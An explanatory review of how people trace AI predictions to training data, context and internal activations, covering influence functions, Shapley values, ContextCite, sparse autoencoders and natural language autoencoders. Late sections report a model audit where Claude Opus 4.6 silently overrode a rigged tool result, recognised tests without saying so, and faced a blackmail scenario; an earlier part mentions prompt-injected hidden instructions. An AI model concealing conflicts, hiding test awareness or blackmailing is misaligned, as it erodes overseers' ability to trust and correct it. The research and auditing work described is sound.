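# How people can understand the effect of training data and new inputs on an AI model's predictions

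## What does it mean for an input to shape a later prediction?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants write by repeating this step. The model's predictions depend on the text developers trained it on and the text it is given when someone uses it. Interpretability, also called explainable AI, is the branch of computer science that tries to work out which parts of this text produced a given prediction and how new text would change the model's predictions. The field exists because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

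### Next-token prediction and training

The pieces of text are tokens: short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation marks. Everything the model receives when it makes a prediction, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation, is its context. In mathematical form the model is a function

p(next token | context; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, or weights. These are numbers, billions of them in a large model, which the program combines with the numbers that encode the context. The result is a list of probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The software then picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the function again. If neither the parameters nor the context changes, the probabilities stay the same, so any change in a prediction has to come through one or the other.

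Training sets the parameters. A training example is a stretch of text whose next token the developer already has, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training software computes it and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

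θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss on the current examples, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The goal is to find the parameters with the lowest average loss over the whole training set. No parameter is reserved for a particular example. A step taken for one sentence can change a very large share of the parameters, and later steps change them again.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a broad collection of text. *Facts in Stats* (2025) points out that the facts in this text are not labelled, and suggests that the model learns them largely because the same fact appears in many different wordings. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

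### Two routes for a new fact

Suppose the invented town of Ostley elects Tessa Varrow as mayor after a model's pretraining ends. There are two ways to make the model complete "The mayor of Ostley is" with her name.

A developer can fine-tune the model on news reports of the election. Each gradient step raises the probability of "Varrow" in sentences like those in the reports. The training leaves a change spread over many parameters, but the model does not keep the reports themselves. The change lasts until further training alters it, and it affects everyone who uses this version of the model. An auditor who subtracted the old parameters from the new ones would get a long list of small differences, none of them labelled as being about the mayor of Ostley.

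Alternatively, a user can paste a report into the conversation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model turns the report into activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, and uses them to predict later tokens. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this activation memory, as opposed to the parametric memory held in the weights. Activation memory applies to only one conversation, and the report stops affecting predictions when it drops out of the context. Until then, anyone with access to the context can read the report, edit it, or delete it and run the model again.

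This difference in what people can inspect appears throughout the technical literature. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates stores of text outside the model as the strongest on provenance, permissions and records of deletion, and memory inside the model as the weakest on auditing and deletion. Correcting a fact stored in the weights may take further editing or retraining. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) notes that a system that fetches the source text can reproduce it verbatim, while a model has difficulty doing so from its parameters.

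OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that condenses a user's past ChatGPT conversations and supplies the result as context to later ones. A remark about Ostley in March can therefore shape an answer in June, for that user alone, with no change to the parameters. Context is easy to inspect in principle, but users do not always see all of it. They can review a summary of these memories and sometimes a list of sources under an answer, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that "Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response", and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

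Text that someone gives a model as input can also become training data. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the user leaves a setting on, and Anthropic (2025) introduced a similar choice for new or resumed chats with its model Claude. A report that one person pastes into a chat could therefore influence the parameters used for everyone. Some research systems deliberately let inputs change the parameters. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes test-time training, which updates part of the parameters while the model is in use, and *Cortex* (2026) trains the parameters to keep the benefit of a context after the context is removed.

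Whether a model gets a fact from fine-tuning or from its context also affects what it can do with that fact. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities, some of them always with the name first. They then supplied a description and scored which name the model preferred. Accuracy was near zero after plain fine-tuning but near the maximum when the same dataset was in the context. A model fine-tuned only on "Tessa Varrow is the mayor of Ostley" may thus fail to complete "The mayor of Ostley is". Fine-tuning did about as well as context once the researchers added reversed and inferred statements to the training data, so the gap is not a fixed property of the weights. On other tasks, fine-tuning can do better than context. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context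 Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages defined by formal grammars, and fine-tuning beat examples in the context when the test strings came from the same language as the training strings.

The two routes can interfere with each other. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) fine-tuned models on questions and answers about 75 hypothetical news items. When they placed the news itself before the questions in each training example, the models learned almost nothing. They interpret this as a result of the news in the context already making the right answer probable, which by definition means the loss is low, leaving little gradient to change the parameters.

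### Absent, weaker or different

Saying that the report shaped the answer means that the answer would have been different without the report. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the effect of training data in the same way, as how the model's prediction would change if a training example were missing or slightly altered. To test the effect of text in the context, one can delete it and run the model again. Testing a training example directly requires training a second model without it. Koh and Liang judged this prohibitively slow to repeat for every example, so researchers estimate the effect instead, for instance with influence scores.

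Leaving out the report is only one of several possible comparisons. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing, reweighting and replacing data, and insist that an estimate for one of these does not justify a conclusion about another. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much the answers can differ.

A model is trained on four taxi trips. Two were 1 km and cost €3 each, one was 2 km and cost €6, and one was 2 km and cost €11 because of a traffic jam. The model is fare = w × distance, where w is the only parameter. The value of w that minimises the average squared error is the sum of each distance times its fare, divided by the sum of the squared distances, which is 40/10 = 4. The model therefore predicts €40 for a 10 km trip. In the table, z is the trip in the traffic jam, f is the predicted fare for 10 km,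 and θ is the trained parameter w.

| Change to the jam trip | Quantity | Result for a 10 km trip |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | f(θ without z) − f(θ) | €30, a fall of €10 |
| Give it weight 1 + ε instead of 1 | ∂f/∂ε at ε = 0 | The fare rises at a rate of €6 per unit of weight |
| Replace its fare of €11 with €1 | f(θ with new z) − f(θ) | €20, a fall of €20 |

Removing the trip lowers the fare by €10. Extending the rate of €6 down to a weight of zero gives an estimate of only €6, because the rate changes as the trip loses weight. In a large dataset, the two figures are usually much closer, because one example seldom has so much influence.

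The Ostley reports are similar. If a hundred of them name Varrow, removing one will hardly change the model's prediction. Removing all hundred would probably make the model predict the previous mayor's name again, and replacing "Varrow" with "Hale" in all of them would probably make it predict "Hale".

In the taxi model, the formula for w gives the effect of changing a fare without running the experiment. Each extra euro on the jam trip adds 10 × 2/10 = 2 euros to the prediction. A network with billions of parameters has no such formula. Its parameters start at random values and change over many training steps. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains that such networks have many good solutions, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting values. "The model without this report" could therefore be any of many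 models. When Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with actual retraining, the two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but poorly for neural networks. They traced most of the mismatch to the fact that the estimates approximate the effect of dropping an example while keeping the other predictions near those of the existing model, whereas retraining starts afresh.

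People have long wanted to read models in this way. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace the field to regression modelling more than 200 years ago. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Neural networks had no such rules to list, and in the 2010s researchers in explainable AI developed methods that score the parts of an input by their importance. Other researchers studied what happens inside the networks. Barez and colleagues follow this work from studies of learned representations in 1986, through pictures of what image networks detect, to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. By mid-2024, its methods could extract patterns that people could name from the activity of models with billions of parameters.

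### Traced and understood

Tracing a prediction means identifying the inputs it depends on, under a stated counterfactual. Understanding it also requires an account of how the model gets from those inputs to the prediction, good enough to work out what the model would do in a new case. Suppose a trace of the answer "Varrow" leads to a press release from the Ostley council. The model may have learned from it that Varrow won, or only that her name often appears near the town's. The trace would look the same in both cases. But a later article headed "Varrow loses Ostley recount" should make the answer "Varrow" less likely if the model learned that she won, and more likely if it learned only the association between the names.

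Matlin and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that a pattern people can read in the influential data is not necessarily what makes the model depend on that data. Attribution methods don't explain how the model computes its prediction. According to Barez and colleagues, attribution to training data ignores the internal computation altogether, and attribution to the input identifies what mattered but not how the model used it.

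A faithful explanation reports what actually caused the prediction, even if another explanation sounds just as plausible. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that an explanation can be feasible and still fail to match the causal structure. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, separate an explanation's descriptive accuracy from its relevance to a human audience. Counterfactuals can help test whether an explanation is faithful. If someone attributes the answer "Varrow" to the report in the context, deleting the report should change the answer. This test can mislead when the fact is in both the training data and the context, because a model fine-tuned on the election may give the same answer after the deletion even though it had been using the report.

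Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs after seeing an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two ways to measure it with human subjects. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to produce a different one. The taxi model is simple enough for people to do both by hand.

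An explanation can have either simulatability or faithfulness without the other. A complete printout of a large network's parameters and arithmetic would be faithful, but no one could use it to predict a single word. The rule "the model gives whichever name appears nearest to the town's" is easy to apply and might correctly predict most answers to questions about mayors, even if the model works in some other way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The recount headline would test the nearest-name rule in this way, because the rule implies an answer that the model may not give.

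## Which parts of an input produced a given prediction?

Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a prediction. The parts can be pixels, words, or whole documents in a chatbot's context. Methods differ in how they remove or change a part, so their scores can differ a great deal.

### Deletion and Shapley values

The most direct method, leave-one-out, is to delete one part of the input, run the model again and see how far the output falls. Suppose a model learned nothing about Ostley in training and has two sentences in its context. The output is 1 if the model names Varrow as Ostley's mayor and 0 otherwise. With neither sentence present, the output is 0.

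In one version of the example, the sentences are "The winner of the June vote became mayor of Ostley" and "Tessa Varrow won the June vote", and the answer depends on both. Deleting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each sentence gets a credit of 1. The credits add up to 2, although the output is only 1. In the other version, each sentence separately reports that Varrow is mayor, and either is enough. Deleting one leaves the output at 1, so both get a credit of 0, even though the answer came from them.

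The Shapley value avoids both results. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperated. The calculation adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the output when part i arrives:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of parts, S ranges over all groups of parts that exclude i, |S| is the size of the group, and f(S) is the output when only that group is present. The fraction is the share of orders in which the parts before i are exactly those in S. Two sentences can be added in two orders. If the model needs both, the output rises when the second is added. If either is enough, it rises when the first is added. Each sentence is first in one order and second in the other, so it gets ½ in both cases.

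| | Output with neither, one, both | Deletion credit for each | Shapley credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model needs both sentences | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Either sentence is enough | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | ½ |

The Shapley credits add up correctly, but they are the same in both rows, so someone who saw only these credits could not work out what deleting one sentence would do.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method SHAP on the Shapley value formula. They considered explanations that give each input one score and add the scores up, and showed that Shapley values are the only such scores with three properties. First, the scores and a base value add up to the model's output. Second, an absent input gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs,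 that input's score does not fall.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so researchers have to substitute something for it. SHAP averages the model's output over other values the input could take, and in practice it usually assumes that the inputs are independent. With text, researchers can delete the words or replace them with a placeholder.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradients measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. For a language model, the inputs are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all of them, without a separate run for each part of the input.

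However, a gradient describes only very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, which represents the absence of the input, to the actual input x:

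IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the model's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

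The user has to choose the baseline, such as a black image or token vectors of zeros. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

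### Long contexts

For a context of 98 sentences, leave-one-out takes 98 extra runs, and an exact Shapley calculation would involve about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations. Lundberg and Lee had already estimated Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of combinations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fitted a similar simple model to the answers of language models. Their method works as follows:

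1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of the sentences, delete the rest, and compute the probability p that the model now gives to its original answer. Repeat this for, say, 32 subsets.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fit the linear model b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the results. Here d is the number of sentences, and v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was not.
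4. Use the weight w_i as the score of sentence i.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. This suits the problem because only a few sentences usually matter to a given statement. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much less probable the answer became. They also measured how well the scores predicted the ranking of random deletions by their effect, which is called the linear datamodeling score. On two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and the other baselines. When an attacker hid instructions in a document and the model followed them, ContextCite also ranked the hidden text as the most influential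 source more than 95% of the time.

These scores indicate which text led the model to its answer, whereas a citation usually indicates which text supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer as a result, ContextCite should point to that sentence, even though it doesn't support the answer. A citation tool that looks for supporting text might find nothing.

A linear model also has no term for the combined effect of two sentences. An ordinary least-squares fit to the four possible outputs in the Ostley example gives each sentence ½ in both versions, just as Shapley values do, and is off by ¼ on every output. *SPEX* (2025) and its successor *ProxySPEX* (2025) add interaction terms. For two sentences, the interaction is the output with both, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. It is +1 if the model needs both sentences and −1 if either is enough,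 so it distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley values. A long text has too many combinations to search them all, so SPEX relies on the observation that a small number of interactions often drive a model's output. In tests that removed the inputs each method selected, ProxySPEX identified significantly more influential inputs than a LASSO fit did.

Much of the other work since ContextCite has aimed to reduce the computation it needs, because every new answer requires its own set of runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a model draws on each earlier token. A plain average of these weights had done nearly as well as ContextCite on one model but badly on another. The paper's method, AT2, learns from a training set of deletions how much to count each of the model's attention heads, the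 components that produce the weights. Scoring a new answer then takes only a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed. AT2 performed about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for each answer, with a fraction of the computation. It can also attribute a final answer to steps in the reasoning the model wrote before it.

ContextCite needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often do not expose. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) avoids this requirement by choosing which deletions to try next based on the results so far. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) shows how many model calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score at once. Its guarantee depends on the model being sufficiently stable.

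Researchers now also apply attribution to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), ContextCite's top-ranked sentence was a correct one in 81% of test cases, compared with 94% for the paper's own method. The exact rates are 13/16 and 15/16, so the test set may have been very small. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through the turns of an agent's conversation. In that paper, each ContextCite call took 64 passes over the whole conversation, while attention-based methods took one.

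### Randomisation checks

Attributing a prediction to the pixels of an image produces a saliency map, a picture that highlights the important regions. These maps often look convincing, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be misleading. In one check, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned parameters are replaced. In another check, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the maps with those of a normally trained network.

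Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the parameters were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without training.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. They attributed the outline to the formula, which multiplies the gradients by the input. Someone looking at the map could therefore mistake the bird's shape for evidence about the network.

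Later work disputed how much the checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the parameter check depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random parameters. Failing a check therefore does not rule out a method for every task. Passing also does not show that a method's scores are right, since a map could change with the parameters and still be wrong.

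### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can learn from attribution scores how a model responds to changes in one feature, meaning one input variable. For example, the user might want to know whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. The main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

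The theorem makes two further assumptions. The first is that the input can vary within some distance δ of its current value and that the baseline includes values beyond that distance. The second is that the model comes from a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the current value with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

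Now take any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling with income. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first, and sensitivity that of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. For every test that uses only the attribution scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin does equally well. The proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the current value, some model in the class has both. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has an integrated gradients score of 1 at x = 2 because its output rose between the baseline and that point, yet small changes in x there have no effect. The score depends on changes far from the current value, so it is a poor guide to the nearby behaviour the user is asking about.

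The theorem rules out a guarantee for the whole class of models, but it does not show that SHAP fails on each one. It does not apply if the user knows, for instance, that the model is linear. It also does not apply to plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes. But the problem extends beyond contrived models. Across eight standard datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

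One approach is to decide on the exact question and then query the model many times. If any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output, about 20,000 evaluations would detect the effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

ContextCite is closer to this remedy than to the methods the theorem covers. The theorem requires features that can take more than two values, whereas ContextCite treats each sentence as either present or absent. ContextCite also derives its scores from actual deletions, so they can support predictions about further deletions, which the linear datamodeling score tests. The scores don't support predictions about rewording a sentence.

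*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. If two inputs carry much the same information, their order of importance may be reversed between equally good models. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and place one input above the other in every pair. An auditor who wants a stable ranking may have to accept ties.

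### When the model already knows the answer

When the same fact is in both the context and the parameters, deleting it from the context can leave the prediction unchanged, just as deleting one of the two reports did, because the model's memory is enough on its own. Shapley values gave each report ½ only because the calculation included a run with neither report. That calculation isn't possible here, because nobody can delete a memory from the parameters for one run.

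Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on cybersecurity documents and ran ContextCite and three other methods on the same contexts before and after. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. The researchers also adapted the methods to label each passage as already in the training data or new, and none got more than about 52% right, where guessing gives 50%. That test is a little unfair, since a model can rely on a passage in its context even if it saw the same passage in training.

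Trinh and colleagues also found that the usual measures overstate how well these methods work. ContextCite's datamodeling score on Wikipedia questions reached 0.97 out of 1 with one model, but the method and the measure are both based on how deletions change the probability of an answer. When they tested whether the largest model, before any fine-tuning, still answered correctly, deleting ContextCite's top-ranked passage removed only 7% of the accuracy that the context had added. Other passages could often supply the same information.

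In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced facts instead of deleting them. They gave six models of up to 14 billion parameters questions along with retrieved passages. When a value such as a year appeared in both the answer and the passages, they changed it throughout the passages and asked again. A model that repeats the false value is relying on the passages, while one that gives the original value is relying on memory. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers from the passages.

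The researchers then tested whether attribution scores for the original answers could reveal which ones came from memory. On a 7-billion-parameter model, ContextCite ranked a memory-based answer and a passage-based one in the right order 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. That estimate is rough because only 35 of this model's answers came from memory, but simple leave-one-out also did poorly, at 54% to 67% across the six models. The best approach compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed value, and averaged 79%. But even this mostly detects whether the model knew the value, which doesn't establish that the answer came from memory. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the original values without the passages, yet it followed the altered text in 191 of those cases.

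Replacing part of the input is a more direct test, but the result depends on what replaces it. When Abbas and colleagues changed a year by 2 to 5 years, the same model answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they changed it by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model they tested gave both the false value and the true one, with a note that the source seemed to be wrong.

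## What can be read from a model's internal activity?

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have first derived "Texas" from "Dallas", or it may have memorised a similar sentence. Deleting "Dallas" would probably change the answer in either case, so researchers have to look at the model's activations to tell which happened.

### Inside a transformer

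Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "is" can receive information about "Dallas". Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number a, its activation, from the vector h at that position. It then adds a fixed vector w, multiplied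 by a, to the residual stream:

h_new = h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_n w_n

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Early results were discouraging. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons counted as interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

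The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is represented by a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and these directions overlap. The overlaps do little harm because most concepts are absent from any given text. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents mayors as (1, 0), taxis as (0, 1) and rain as about (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron looks polysemantic because it is active for both mayors and rain, although each concept has a separate direction.

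A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions d_i, each of length 1, and rewrites an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The weight f_i, which is zero or positive, is the strength of feature i. As Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes it, the training objective combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the strengths:

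‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. In the example, the activation (0.7, 0.7) could be rain at strength 1, or mayors and taxis at strength 0.7 each. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so the autoencoder represents it as rain. That is wrong if the text was about mayors and taxis.

Researchers soon applied the method to large models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an autoencoder with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the autoencoder's objective doesn't reward features for being readable. Someone has to name each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes using language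 models for this, since there are too many features for people to name. A name can predict when a feature is active even if it describes only something correlated with the feature, but its predictions may then be wrong on new data.

Sparse autoencoders also lose information that evidently matters to a model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

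### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't explain how they combine to produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these combinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the MLP neurons. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the two models' activations. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output, and drew the result as an attribution graph. After removing the minor contributions, they grouped features with related meanings by hand.

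For the prompt about Dallas, the graph contained a path in two steps. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". But a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the strength of these features inside Claude itself:

| Change inside the model | Completion |
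|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

The researchers had taken the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. If the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, we would not expect this swap to produce "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut alongside the two steps. This kind of explanation comes close to the first section's standard for understanding, because it predicted what the model would do under new conditions.

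Some tests of a graph are less informative. The intervention method holds some activations fixed, which guarantees that certain effects between features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's output.

Researchers found attribution graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also contain error nodes, which no one can interpret. Because the graphs take the attention patterns as given, they can show that information from "Dallas" mattered but not why an attention head attended to that word over another. This is a large gap for someone who wants to know why one sentence in a long context influenced an answer.

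### Natural language autoencoders

Attribution graphs take a lot of expert work for each prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method whose output is ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector ĥ. Training lowers the average squared distance between the two vectors, ‖h − ĥ‖².

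The reconstructor learns through ordinary gradient steps. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A description scores well if the reconstructor can rebuild h from it, so a description in a code that no human could read could also score well. To keep the descriptions in English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

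The researchers measured success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. Across three Claude models, the descriptions also became more informative on five tasks where the researchers knew what an activation ought to contain, though on one of these the score for Claude Opus 4.6 only rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so the verbalizer's descriptions probably didn't depend on a code hidden in the choice of words.

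Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation the model replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the only apparent clue, the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. The researchers therefore suspected faulty fine-tuning examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Reading activations helped connect a strange prediction to the training data, though retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test of the connection.

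In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool returned anything, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92.

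The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model was test-aware in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those it never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations with users who had allowed training on their data. As expected, the measure rose when the researchers added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic. They caution that these percentages are useful only for comparisons. In one test,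 where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own words did.

NLAs often make things up, and the rate did not fall during training. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced a false claim that the text mentioned a specific chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several tokens. They recommend reading for themes and checking any conclusion by another method. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar record of what the model was doing.

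Šekrst and Geld object on this basis that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains it. In their example, a description might read that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second half could be false without lowering the reconstruction score. They also observe that a state that tracks artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same results on all the tests of evaluation awareness as a belief about being tested.

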